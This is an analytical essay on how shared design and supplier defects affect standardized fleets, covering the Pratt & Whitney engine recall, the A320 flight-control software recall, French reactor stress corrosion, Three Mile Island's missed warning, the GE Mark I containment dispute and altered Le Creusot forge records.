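A turbine disk is the heavy wheel that holds the turbine blades. To make one, manufacturers spray molten nickel alloy into droplets, which harden into powder, and then compress and forge the powder into a solid piece. The process normally produces very strong, uniform metal, but a speck of foreign material in the powder becomes a flaw inside the disk. The disk heats up and spins at high speed on every flight, and stress concentrates around the flaw until a crack forms and grows. The disk can then burst long before the end of its approved life. An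 engine's casing can usually contain a broken blade, but a large piece of a disk can tear through it and into the wing or cabin.

Two engine failures led to the discovery. In March 2020 a turbine disk burst during an A321's takeoff run. The engine was a V2500, an older model that Pratt makes with partners. In December 2022 a compressor rotor broke up in a PW1100G, also during takeoff. Both crews stopped on the runway. After the second failure Pratt reviewed its production records and parts returned from service, and traced the break-up to a flaw in the metal powder. Several engine models contained the same material, so a failure in one meant that the others might have the same flaw.

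On 4 August 2023, Pratt told airlines to remove and inspect a first group of engines by 15 September, according to its parent company, RTX (2026). In November, Pratt extended the plan to the rest of the PW1100G fleet. Airlines had to inspect some turbine and compressor parts and retire others, and the FAA made the work compulsory through airworthiness directives. Hartford Business Journal puts the number of affected engines, built between 2015 and 2021, at more than 1,000.

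RTX recorded a charge of $2.9 billion in the third quarter of 2023 to cover compensation for airlines and extra maintenance. That covered only Pratt's 51% share of the engine programme, so the implied cost to all the partners was about $5.7 billion. As of June 2026, Pratt still had $0.4 billion set aside to compensate airlines. RTX says other Pratt engines contain parts made from the affected powder, but it does not expect a significant financial effect from them.

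### Why the repairs took years

The cracks start beneath the surface, so inspectors look for them with ultrasound after a workshop has removed the engine from the aircraft and dismantled it. In September 2023 RTX estimated that each engine would be out of service for 250 to 300 days, including the wait for a workshop. It forecast that about 650 aircraft would be grounded at the peak in early 2024, and an average of 350 from 2024 to 2026.

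The number of engines out of use depends on how quickly they arrive at the shop and how long they stay there. If two engines arrive each day and each is away for 275 days, 550 will be out of use at any time. Halving the stay would return 275 to service. Spare engines can keep some of the affected aircraft flying, but airlines and Pratt had not bought enough spares for a recall of this size.

Pratt increased its output of overhauled PW1100Gs by about 30% in 2024, according to RTX, and its repair network grew to 18 facilities. In the first nine months of 2025, output was 21% higher than a year earlier, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of RTX's earnings call. RTX linked further increases to the supply of forgings and castings, which few companies can make to the required standard.

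New engines need many of the same materials. Leeham News' *RTX Q1 2026 Earnings* (2026) describes tension between Pratt and Airbus over how to divide them between new and grounded aircraft. Airbus delivered only 114 aircraft in the first quarter of 2026 and postponed its target of 75 A320-family jets a month to late 2027. In July 2026 the head of Pratt's commercial engine business reported progress on the A320 engines but gave no date for finishing. RTX still expected the number of grounded aircraft to remain elevated through the end of the year.

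A second engine supplier limited the damage, since A320neos with CFM engines kept flying. It did not help airlines that had chosen Pratt for their whole fleet, because an aircraft built for one engine cannot simply be fitted with the other. CFM was also struggling to meet demand from Airbus and Boeing. With a third engine maker in the market, Pratt would probably have had fewer engines to repair, though the third maker would not have produced parts for them. The 737 MAX has only one engine option, the LEAP, so a serious defect in that engine could ground every MAX.

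### When both engines share the fault

The Boeing 787 also comes with a choice of GE or Rolls-Royce engines. From 2016 airlines found that turbine blades in Rolls-Royce's Trent 1000 were corroding and cracking earlier than expected. Cracks later appeared in compressor blades. More than 40 aircraft were out of service at the worst point, and Rolls-Royce eventually put the cash cost at about £2.4 billion. Airlines with GE engines could keep flying their 787s normally.

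The Trent's compressor problem also weakened the usual argument for flying long distances over water with two engines. If one engine fails, the other can take the aircraft to an airport, and two independent failures on the same flight are extremely unlikely. But both engines on a 787 are the same model. After one failed, the pilots would have to run the other at high power for a long time, which could make its compressor blades vibrate and crack. In 2018 regulators therefore required the most affected 787s to stay within 140 minutes of a suitable airport, down from 330.

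That restriction lengthened some routes and made others impossible, but it let airlines keep using the aircraft while Rolls-Royce designed new blades and found room in its workshops. Regulators could restrict flights instead of grounding the aircraft because the danger was greatest in a particular kind of flight. Keeping an A320neo near an airport would not have removed the danger from Pratt's contaminated powder, because a turbine disk with a hidden crack can burst on any takeoff.

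### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air with the autopilot on, when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet before the autopilot corrected the descent. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of the investigators' records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

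The suspected component was the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which converts commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the elevators and ailerons. The aircraft has two ELACs. *Single Event Upset*, an account by SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, describes how Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components. Airbus ruled out every explanation except a "bit flip", in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse.

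Bit flips are a familiar hazard at cruising altitude, and aircraft computers normally tolerate them. In one common design, three channels perform the same calculation and the system uses the result that at least two of them produce. Software can add protection by keeping three copies of important data and repairing any copy that differs from the other two. A software change can therefore make a computer more vulnerable to radiation even if its chips stay the same.

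The suspect software, version L104, was itself a safety improvement. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus had designed it to protect against loss of control in flight. On 28 November Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+. According to Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the fault could, in the worst case, move the elevators sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. EASA required airlines to make the change before the next flight after 29 November, but let them fly aircraft without passengers to a place where mechanics could do the work.

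The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. ARY News' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* gives the A320-family fleet as about 11,300, so roughly half were affected. The rest had other software or a newer computer. The relevant design was therefore a combination of computer and software, so an aircraft's age or the timing of its last update could determine whether it was safe to fly.

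Airbus estimated that the change would take three hours of labour. On many aircraft, mechanics could load the old software into the existing computers; on others, they had to replace the computers. Within days fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Airlines had corrected more than 98% of the affected fleet over a weekend.

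As with the 737's rudder, a single manufacturer could organise the correction for every airline. But airlines that needed replacement computers had to go to Thales, which made them.

### What investigators have found since

Airbus initially blamed "intense solar radiation", but no solar particle storm was under way on the day of the JetBlue flight. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. Cosmic rays arrive all the time and would tend to affect one aircraft at a time, while a solar storm could affect many aircraft within the same few hours. A solar storm did reach Earth on 11 November, more than two weeks before the recall, and raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times the usual level while thousands of A320s were still flying with L104.

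The NTSB's preliminary report in January 2026 described the ELAC's software design only as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, used similar wording about a malfunction of the computer. In the same directive, EASA is more certain that the software update introduced a "susceptibility". L104 may therefore have had a dangerous weakness even if that weakness did not cause the JetBlue incident.

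Dewi Daniels, an engineer who has worked on safety-critical aircraft software, suspects that the weakness arose because L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, and because the software did not protect its data well enough (*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, 2026). He calls this a guess, since Airbus has not published the details.

The French accident investigation agency BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says that the nose-down movement probably happened as control passed from one ELAC to the other. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus claim that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during such switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They have not proved this, and radiation could still have caused the incident, because a bit flip in one computer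 could have made the other take over. If the passengers are right, however, airlines had precursors to the incident and did not act on them, and going back to L103+ may not have removed the whole problem.

### What a grounding says about safety

The A320 recall affected far more aircraft than Pratt's engine defect but disrupted flying much less, because the repairs were quicker. If all 6,000 A320s had been out of service for three days, airlines would have lost 18,000 aircraft-days. RTX's forecast of 350 grounded aircraft over three years comes to about 380,000 aircraft-days, more than twenty times as many.

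Groundings also don't reliably show how dangerous an industry is. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, but the A320 recall followed an incident with minor injuries, and the contaminated powder had not caused a fatal crash when Pratt began its recall. In the A320 and Pratt cases, the manufacturer and regulators probably acted early enough to prevent accidents, although nobody can know how many. An industry that never grounded anything might have excellent designs or might be failing to find its defects.

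Regulators need less evidence before they act when the fix is easy. EASA ordered the A320 change within a month, based on an unproven explanation, and most airlines could comply in a few hours. If there had been no earlier software to return to, EASA would have had to choose between grounding half the world's A320s for months and letting them fly with a suspected fault in their controls.

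## France's standardized reactors and the defects they share

In late 2021 Électricité de France (EDF) found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of one of its newest reactors. EDF had no quick repair for the cracks like the one for the A320, so within two months it had taken all four reactors of that type out of service, at the start of a winter when Europe was already short of energy. EDF runs all of France's nuclear power plants, which supply about two-thirds of the country's electricity.

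### One operator and a few designs

France ordered most of its reactors in the decade after the 1973 oil crisis. EDF bought them in batches of near-identical units from a single vendor, Framatome, which at first built to designs licensed from the American firm Westinghouse. All are pressurized water reactors, in which water carries heat from the core through a primary circuit to the steam generators. High pressure keeps this water from boiling. In the steam generators, it heats water in a separate circuit to make the steam that drives the turbine.

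A map by ASN, then France's nuclear safety authority, divides the fleet into five series.

| Series | Reactors | Power of each |
|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 4 | 900 MW |
| CPY | 28 | 900 MW |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 MW |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 MW |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 MW |

A newer 1,600 MW design, the EPR at Flamanville, has since joined these 56.

ASN merged with its technical adviser, IRSN, in 2025 to form ASNR, according to Public Sénat's *Sûreté nucléaire : en pleine réorganisation, l’ASNR alerte sur son manque de moyens*. ASNR's *Les centrales nucléaires d’EDF* (2026) describes differences between the reactor series that matter for safety. The 900 MW reactors sit inside a single concrete wall with a metal lining, while the 1,300 and 1,450 MW reactors have two concrete walls and no lining. When EDF first pressure-tested the 1,300 MW reactor buildings after about ten years of service, some inner walls leaked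 more than their designers had expected, because the concrete had deformed and some of the steel cables inside it had slackened. EDF sealed the worst walls with resin. The lined 900 MW buildings did not have this problem.

### What France gained from repeating designs

EDF must re-examine the safety of each reactor every ten years. According to ASN, it first studies the questions common to all reactors of the same power, then applies the results to each one. In July 2025, ASNR was therefore able to set conditions for running all twenty 1,300 MW reactors to 50 years. The first of them began its ten-yearly inspection six months later. Operators can also train on similar simulators, and one plant can use another's spare parts.

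*Standardization, Diversity and Learning* (David and Rothwell, 1996) treats standardization as a trade-off. Builders and operators get better at a design by repeating it, but they find out which design is best only by trying several. Suppose each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10%. The sixteenth copy of one design then costs 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the first. If a utility splits sixteen reactors evenly among four designs, the last copy of each costs 0.9², or 81%, of the first. The extra money buys knowledge about three more designs, which is worth most to a utility that will build many more reactors. France avoided some of this expense by starting from a design that American utilities had already tried.

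Richard Lester and Mark McCabe (1993) compared American and French plants in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power Plant Operation*. They found that plants improved with other reactors' experience as well as their own, and that the structure of the French industry helped this learning. But France had similar reactors, several to a site, and a single operator, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the designs and how much from the single operator. Lester and McCabe also studied operating performance rather than safety.

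Construction costs test the benefits of repetition more directly. *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, by Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2015), used figures published by France's national audit office in 2012 and found that earlier research had exaggerated the rise in French costs. Larger reactors cost more, but there was evidence of learning among reactors of the same size and type. EDF therefore lost some of that benefit each time it moved to a bigger model.

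### Cracked vessel heads

In September 1991 EDF was pressure-testing the primary circuit of the Bugey 3 reactor when the head of the reactor vessel leaked. Control rods enter the vessel through tubes welded into this head, and one tube had cracked all the way through. The tubes were made of Inconel 600, a nickel alloy chosen because it resists corrosion, but it cracked in very hot water under the stresses left by welding. EDF found cracks at other reactors and replaced vessel heads across the fleet, using a more resistant alloy.

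The same alloy was used in the steam generators, in the thousands of thin tubes that separate the radioactive water of the primary circuit from the water that becomes steam. If a tube breaks, radioactive water can bypass the containment building. EDF has replaced the steam generators at 26 reactors whose tubes were made of Inconel 600 without heat treatment, and ASNR counts another 21 that still have a heat-treated version of the alloy.

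Standardization made these repairs a national programme, but it does not explain why the alloy cracked. Inconel 600 also cracked in plants of different designs in the United States and elsewhere.

### Steel with too much carbon

The rounded bottom of a steam generator is a single forging made from a very large steel ingot. As the ingot cools, carbon collects in the part that solidifies last, and the forge has to cut that part away. If some of it remains, that zone of the finished piece is hard but less tough, so a crack could spread through it more easily, particularly if cold water suddenly chilled the hot metal.

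Tests for the new Flamanville reactor revealed high-carbon zones in its vessel, and EDF then looked for them in its operating plants. By 2016 it had identified 18 reactors with suspect steam generators. The suspect parts came from Creusot Forge in France and Japan Casting & Forging Corporation. In October ASN ordered EDF to inspect five reactors within three months, which meant stopping them earlier than planned. EDF measured the carbon and calculated that the steel was still strong enough, and ASN let the reactors restart with precautions against sudden temperature changes.

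The suspect parts were in both 900 MW and 1,450 MW reactors, while other reactors of the same series had sound ones. The affected plants shared a supplier and a steelmaking method. Even if France had bought its reactors from several vendors, those vendors might have used the same forges, since few companies can make parts that large.

A defect found the following year was more clearly tied to a reactor series. Inspectors at Golfech found a weakness in a tank in the cooling system for the emergency diesel generators. According to Enerdata's *The French ASN reports a default on twenty 1.3 GW nuclear reactors*, the same weakness was then found at all twenty 1,300 MW reactors. An earthquake might have disabled the backup power supply at any of them.

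### How the pipes at Civaux cracked

The cracks found in 2021 were in the safety injection system, which pumps water into the primary circuit if the circuit leaks. EDF was inspecting the Civaux 1 reactor during a scheduled ultrasonic check for thermal fatigue, which is metal damage caused by repeated heating and cooling. On 21 October it told the regulator that it had found possible damage near the pipe welds, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system of Civaux NPP* (2021). Laboratory tests on sections cut from the pipes identified stress corrosion rather than thermal fatigue.

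EDF (2022) reports signs of damage at two welds, one on each side of a bend, on all four of the reactor's injection lines. An inspection in 2011 had found none. Having several lines gives less protection when they all share a flaw, as with the two engines on a 787. IRSN's *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les reacteurs EDF* (2022) points out that a broken injection line would be a leak from the primary circuit. The break would cause the accident that the system exists to control and disable part of the system at the same time.

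Stress corrosion requires a susceptible metal, a force pulling on it, and water of a certain temperature and chemistry. The crack starts on the inside of the pipe and deepens slowly along the boundaries between the metal's grains. Engineers had thought the stainless steel in these pipes would resist stress corrosion.

*Stress corrosion cracking in French reactors* (Simon, 2024) attributes much of the force to temperature differences inside the injection pipes. These pipes branch off the main coolant pipe, and the water in them normally stands still. Hot water swirling in the main pipe reaches some way into the branch. If the branch is long enough, hot water settles above cooler water further along, so the top of the pipe expands more than the bottom. This uneven expansion pushes the pipe to bend, which strains its welds. A short branch avoids the problem because its whole length stays at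 the temperature of the main pipe.

The series fared so differently because their injection pipes follow different routes, and some routes put more strain on the welds. World Nuclear News' *EDF posts record loss in France due to reactor outages* reports that EDF identified 16 reactors as the most affected: the four N4s and twelve 1,300 MW reactors. Those twelve were the P'4 series, and EDF decided to replace the vulnerable pipes on all of them without waiting to find cracks in each. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* says that treating the whole series together made the work easier to schedule.

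Pipe layout did not explain every crack. In early 2023 EDF found one at Penly 1 that was 155 mm long and up to 23 mm deep in a wall 27 mm thick, according to ASN's *Stress corrosion* (2023). By cautious calculations, a crack could threaten a pipe once it was 5 to 7 mm deep. EDF had considered that pipe safe because of its layout. But workers building the plant had ground out a flaw in the weld and welded it again. In an ordinary weld, the stresses left in the metal tend to stop a crack about a quarter of the way through the wall. A repair can change those stresses and let the crack grow deeper.

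Weld repairs differ from plant to plant, so two reactors built from the same drawings can carry different risks. Simon adds that temperatures inside the pipes vary between plants of the same design. After Penly, EDF's inspection programme included every weld on these pipes that builders had repaired during construction.

### Stopping reactors in the middle of an energy crisis

EDF shut down the Civaux 2 reactor in November 2021 to inspect the same welds early. On 16 December it began shutting down the two N4 reactors at Chooz because it could not rule out a fault common to the series. IRSN (2021) called that decision satisfactory from a safety point of view. By the end of January, ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022) had confirmed the problem at Penly 1, a reactor of a different series.

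By 1 November 2022 only 30 of the 56 reactors were running, according to EDF's *Significant downturn in results in a context of French power output shortfall* (2023). Corrosion was one reason, but EDF was also catching up on maintenance delayed by the pandemic. Nuclear output for the year fell by 81.7 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 23%, to 279 TWh. That was the lowest since 1988, according to the BBC's *EDF*, and France became a net importer of electricity for the first time in decades.

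The four N4 reactors, with a combined capacity of 5.8 gigawatts, could account for a large part of the fall. If they had been idle for all of 2022 and would otherwise have run at the fleet's 2021 average of about 68% of capacity, the lost output would have been about 35 TWh, or two-fifths of the total fall.

EDF had to buy replacement electricity when prices were exceptionally high. Its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization fell from €18 billion in 2021 to a loss of €5 billion in 2022, and its net loss was €17.9 billion. Enerdata's *EDF (France) posted a €17.9bn loss in 2022* also attributes the loss to low hydroelectric output and the government's limits on consumer prices. EDF sought €8.34 billion in compensation for those limits, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). If that claim was accurate, the limits caused more than a third of the €23 billion fall in earnings,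 so the loss is a poor measure of what the cracks cost.

ASN warned in 2013 that France needed enough spare generating capacity to cope if a shared defect stopped several reactors at once. It repeated the warning after 2022, and ASNR did again in its report on 2025. The safety authority is not responsible for electricity supply, but without spare capacity, every order to stop a reactor becomes a decision about power cuts. According to La Gazette France's *Nucléaire*, Pierre-Marie Abadie, the head of ASNR, told AFP in October 2026 that the government should never have to choose between safety and supply.

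The shortage drew the regulator into energy policy. In 2022 ASN's president urged France to reconsider its plan to close a dozen reactors, citing the risk to supply, according to NucNet's *ASN president says preparation needed for lifetime extensions and new build*. That summer, during a drought and heatwave, ASN waived limits on the heat that plants could discharge, for the first time since 2003. The waivers kept five reactors running and, according to ASN (2023), had no effect on nuclear safety.

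There is no comparable sign that ASN let EDF run reactors that ASN thought dangerous. EDF stopped its most powerful reactors in winter, on limited evidence, and ASN supported the decision. But EDF acted voluntarily, so this doesn't show whether ASN would have forced the reactors to shut down if EDF had resisted. The inspection plan that ASN accepted in July 2022 also let EDF inspect less susceptible reactors later. That was sensible engineering and good for the electricity supply, but the deep crack at Penly was on a line that EDF had ranked as low risk.

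### New cracks in replacement pipes

By early 2026 EDF had inspected more than 1,200 welds and found more than 80 stress corrosion cracks deeper than 2 mm. That is about one for every 15 welds inspected, but EDF chose many of those welds because it considered them most at risk. It expected to have checked about 55% of the potentially affected welds on the safety injection and shutdown cooling systems by the end of the year.

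In 2025 inspectors found new stress corrosion and fatigue damage in pipes that EDF had installed in 2022. The original pipes at Civaux had shown no such damage after about a decade of service, so age cannot be the main explanation. Dissolved oxygen may contribute. Révolution Énergétique's *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n’est plus un problème selon l’ASNR* notes that EDF, unlike operators in many other countries, does not remove the air from the water it adds to the primary circuit. The role of oxygen is still uncertain, and EDF is fitting instruments to several reactors to study conditions inside the pipes.

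ASNR nevertheless considers the situation under control, because EDF knows which pipes are vulnerable, can detect the cracks and can replace damaged sections. Abadie said in January 2026 that stress corrosion would be part of the life of the plants. EDF has begun using an American technique that squeezes a pipe with a metal collar to counteract the pulling force on the weld, so that a reactor can keep running until its next scheduled stop. This makes the electricity supply more secure, but EDF must rely more on inspectors to find the cracks and measure them correctly.

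Inspectors do miss things. At Nogent 1 in 2025, EDF found marks on X-rays of welds in the pipes that feed water to the steam generators. The marks turned out to be harmless, but they had been visible on X-rays from several earlier inspections and nobody had followed them up.

Shared calculations can also be inaccurate for an individual reactor. Neutrons from the core gradually make a reactor vessel's steel more brittle, and EDF predicts the effect with a general formula. Samples from Penly 1 show more embrittlement than the formula predicts. ASNR has accepted that the 1,300 MW vessels can run until their fifth ten-yearly inspection, but it has asked EDF for further work on Penly 1's vessel.

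The reactors are also reaching old age at about the same time, because EDF brought most of them into service within about fifteen years. On 1 January 2026, 25 of the 56 had passed 40 years. If they all had to close at a similar age, France would quickly lose much of its electricity supply. ASN called this danger a "cliff-edge", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Can France rely on its nuclear fleet for a low carbon 2050*. In its draft opinion of October 2026, ASNR found no obstacle to running the reactors beyond 60 years that EDF could not deal with, but it wants more studies.

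ASNR will have to watch for unexpected ageing with less money. In May 2026 Abadie told parliament that ASNR's budget for operations and investment, excluding salaries, was due to shrink by a quarter over three years, and that the cuts would fall on research. The merger has also moved IRSN's experts into the authority they used to advise. The authority's independence matters most when many reactors have to stop, because the state funds ASNR, owns EDF and answers to voters for power cuts.

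### How much of the record comes from standardization

No reactor in this fleet has had an accident that damaged its core. France's two partial fuel meltdowns, in 1969 and 1980, were in an earlier type of gas-cooled reactor at Saint-Laurent. But the fleet's 56 reactors, with an average age of almost 40 years, have accumulated only a little over 2,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a risk as high as one core accident in about 700 reactor-years. A fleet of mixed designs could easily have had the same record.

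The inspections are better evidence, because EDF found the leak at Bugey, the carbon, and the cracks at Civaux before any of them caused an accident. Once engineers had found one damaged weld, standardization helped them know where to look on other reactors of the series, but it did less to help them find the first damaged weld. Simon, who ran the pressure vessels division at ASN, describes the Civaux discovery as accidental, and ASN later told EDF to check more carefully in places where it expects no damage.

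Standardization also explains why the corrosion affected so many reactors, but having several series limited the damage. The 32 reactors of 900 MW were not among the most affected. If EDF had built all 56 reactors with the N4 pipe layout, it might have had to shut down most of the fleet.

A maintenance backlog from the pandemic also contributed to the loss of supply, as did France's dependence on nuclear power, which is greater than any other country's. If the same reactors had supplied a tenth of France's electricity, EDF could have stopped them all without much risk of power cuts. EDF's nuclear output had recovered to 373 TWh by 2025, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Consommation en panne, baisse des prix de l’électricité* (2026).

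EDF now plans six more reactors of a single new design, the EPR2. A group of European regulators has recommended that new plants have shorter auxiliary pipes with fewer welds, and that operators keep a record of every weld repair. In early 2024 EDF had not yet signed contracts for the EPR2's pipes, so it still had time to follow most of that advice.

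## Reactor vendors: warnings not passed on and falsified quality records

EDF runs every French reactor, so it can pass a lesson from one plant to the others internally. In the United States in the 1970s, dozens of utilities ran reactors from four main vendors, and news of a problem at one utility usually had to reach the others through a vendor or the regulator. Engineers at one vendor, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), wrote a warning that could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but the company never sent it to its customers.

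### A stuck valve at Davis-Besse

B&W built pressurized water reactors. The primary circuit includes a tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge, so operators used the level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole circuit contained. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opens if the pressure rises too high.

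On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost water flow to a steam generator. Derivan, the shift supervisor, describes what followed in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. With less heat leaving the primary circuit, its water grew hotter and expanded, and the rising pressure opened the relief valve. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and steam kept escaping.

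Emergency pumps began forcing water into the circuit. But as the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the circuit started to boil, and the steam bubbles pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the water level there rose even though the circuit was losing water. Operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion a sudden rise in pressure could damage the pipes. They therefore cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes, they realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed a second valve in the same line. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was undamaged.

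### Warnings inside Babcock & Wilcox

In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote in a memo that the same event at full power might well have damaged the core. He proposed that operators stop the emergency pumps only when another system was reliably supplying more water, or when both pressure and temperature had returned to normal. He addressed the memo to the licensing manager and copied it to ten colleagues.

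Another department worried that the rule might lead operators to fill the circuit completely, but its question went unanswered for months. The warning "fell between the cracks", according to the *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* by the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter set up to investigate the accident. In April 1978 an engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent B&W a report raising a similar concern. B&W took nine months to reply and did not tell its customers. It also had not disclosed that the valves had stuck open nine times at its plants before the accident.

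### The same sequence at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater. The fault probably began in equipment that purified the water. The relief valve opened and stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps, as operators at Davis-Besse had done.

The reactor was close to full power this time, so its fuel gave off far more heat after the shutdown. A light in the control room also misled the operators. The utility had installed it after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier, but it showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The valve stayed open for more than two hours. Water no longer covered the top of the core, and about half the core melted, although the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside.

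The Kemeny Commission concluded that Dunn's warning, if heeded, could have prevented the accident. Preventing it depended on the utility as well as on B&W. At Three Mile Island, analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened reports from other plants, and the reports sometimes took months to reach the right person. The training department held one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The plant's owners had also misread a 1978 B&W analysis of small leaks and put the mistake into their emergency procedure.

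Nobody at B&W had clear responsibility for turning an engineer's concern into an instruction to customers, although the memo was not secret within the company. The small number of vendors does not explain why the warning failed to arrive, since B&W had only nine reactors in operation and could easily have written to every owner. Fear of liability is also a weak explanation, because a company worried about lawsuits had good reason to send a warning. The plant's owner later sued B&W for not sending one.

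Fragmentation among the operators made matters worse. The utility group that owned Three Mile Island was formally responsible for the plant's design but, by its own account, lacked some of the necessary expertise. A larger operator might have worked out the danger without B&W's help. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also received warnings and disregarded them. Its quality-assurance rules did not cover the relief valve because it did not class the valve as "safety-related". The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, concluded in 1980 that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management rather than equipment.

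### The dispute over General Electric's containment

In the early 1970s the regulator's staff doubted a containment design that General Electric (GE) had already sold widely. GE's boiling water reactors make steam inside the reactor vessel. In the Mark I version, a steel shell shaped like a light bulb surrounds the vessel, and pipes lead from it to a doughnut-shaped tank partly full of water. If a pipe breaks, steam from the reactor bubbles through this water and condenses. This limits the rise in pressure, so the containment can be smaller and weaker than a "dry" one, which must hold all the steam.

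Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had already examined how steam might bypass the water. Hanauer (1972), in *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, recommended that the agency discourage such designs and, after perhaps two years' notice, stop accepting them in new applications. He objected to them for several reasons:

- A valve stuck open between the two compartments would let steam avoid the water and could raise the pressure beyond what the containment could withstand. At the Quad Cities 2 reactor, staff had recently found five such valves partly open, and the indicators, which had backups, had not shown it correctly.
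- Hydrogen from an accident would be more concentrated in a small containment. The smaller GE designs had to be filled with a gas that would not let it burn.
- For ten years GE had interpreted its test results in a way that the agency's staff now believed was wrong, because the tests did not match accident conditions.

Hanauer acknowledged that the water would trap some radioactive iodine but doubted GE's figure for how much. He also questioned whether these containments were much cheaper once all their costs were counted.

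His colleague Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive but rejected it. Hendrie (1972) replied that reversing course "could well be the end of nuclear power". He wrote that a ban would cast doubt on plants that already had licences, could make some GE and Westinghouse plants then under review impossible to license, and would create "more turmoil than I can stand thinking about".

Having so few vendors probably worked against Hanauer here. All of GE's current designs used pressure suppression, as did some of Westinghouse's, which used ice to condense the steam. If there had been many vendors and containment designs, the agency could have rejected one design without threatening so much of the industry. But Hendrie was also weighing the agency's past approvals, which would have been awkward to disown however many vendors there were.

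The memos became a public controversy in 1978, when Hendrie was chairman of the NRC. In a letter to the Senate that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) released, he said his internal notes from those years were often cryptic and occasionally attempts at "wry humor", so outsiders could misread them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments* answered Hanauer's technical concerns. GE had kept the water pool in its next design, the Mark III, but made the containment larger, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Boiling Water Reactor Mark III Containment Concept* (1973).

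### What Fukushima showed about the Mark I

Later studies found a danger that Hanauer's memo had mentioned only briefly. A melting core produces hydrogen and other gases that do not condense in water, and they quickly fill a small containment. Molten fuel might also burn through the Mark I's steel shell. In 1989 the NRC encouraged owners to fit hardened vents, strong pipes that release gas before the containment fails. If the gas passes through the pool first, the water traps some of its radioactive material.

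In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the cores of three Mark I reactors melted. The plant had hardened vents, but workers struggled to open them without electricity or compressed air. Pressure in the containments rose well above the design limit. Hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings and exploded there, but not inside the containments, which the operator had filled with nitrogen.

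The accident confirmed that the Mark I's small volume leaves little time when a core melts, and that a vent is of limited use if it needs power to open. It did not test Hanauer's main worry, that steam would bypass the pool after a pipe break. A dry containment would have given the operators more time, but the cores would still have melted without cooling. Another Mark I reactor on the site, Unit 5, avoided a meltdown because it could draw power from a surviving generator at Unit 6. The loss of power therefore explains the meltdowns, and the containment design helps explain how much radioactive material escaped.

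Even then, the design was too common to abandon easily. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry's safety record, counted 23 Mark I reactors among the 35 boiling water reactors operating in the United States in 2011. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered their owners to install vents that would work during a severe accident.

### Altered records at the Le Creusot forge

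Regulators and buyers cannot easily see inside a thick piece of steel, so they rely on records of how the manufacturer made and tested it. Some of those records were unreliable at the Le Creusot forge in France. Areva, which owned the reactor vendor now called Framatome, had bought the forge in 2006.

After excess carbon was found in the Flamanville reactor vessel in 2014, ASN asked Areva to review the forge's work. De Clercq reports that an outside audit ordered by Areva in 2015 found recurring quality problems. ASN then told Areva to look further back. According to ASN, Areva reported irregularities in April 2016 in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965. Mediapart's *L'effet boomerang* (2017) describes "barred" files, in which the forge's internal record differed from the one it gave the customer. French authorities opened a judicial investigation into suspected falsification.

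By June 2016 EDF had identified 80 irregularities in parts at its operating plants. ASN's *Irregularities detected in Areva's Creusot Forge plant* (2016) lists 21 affected reactors. The forge had withheld from its customers and ASN some information about forging, heat treatment and tests. EDF concluded that 79 of the 80 irregularities did not affect safety. ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017) reports that a wider review later found 601 deviations in the files of twelve reactors. That total includes departures from the forge's internal rules as well as from regulations, so it is not a count of dangerous parts.

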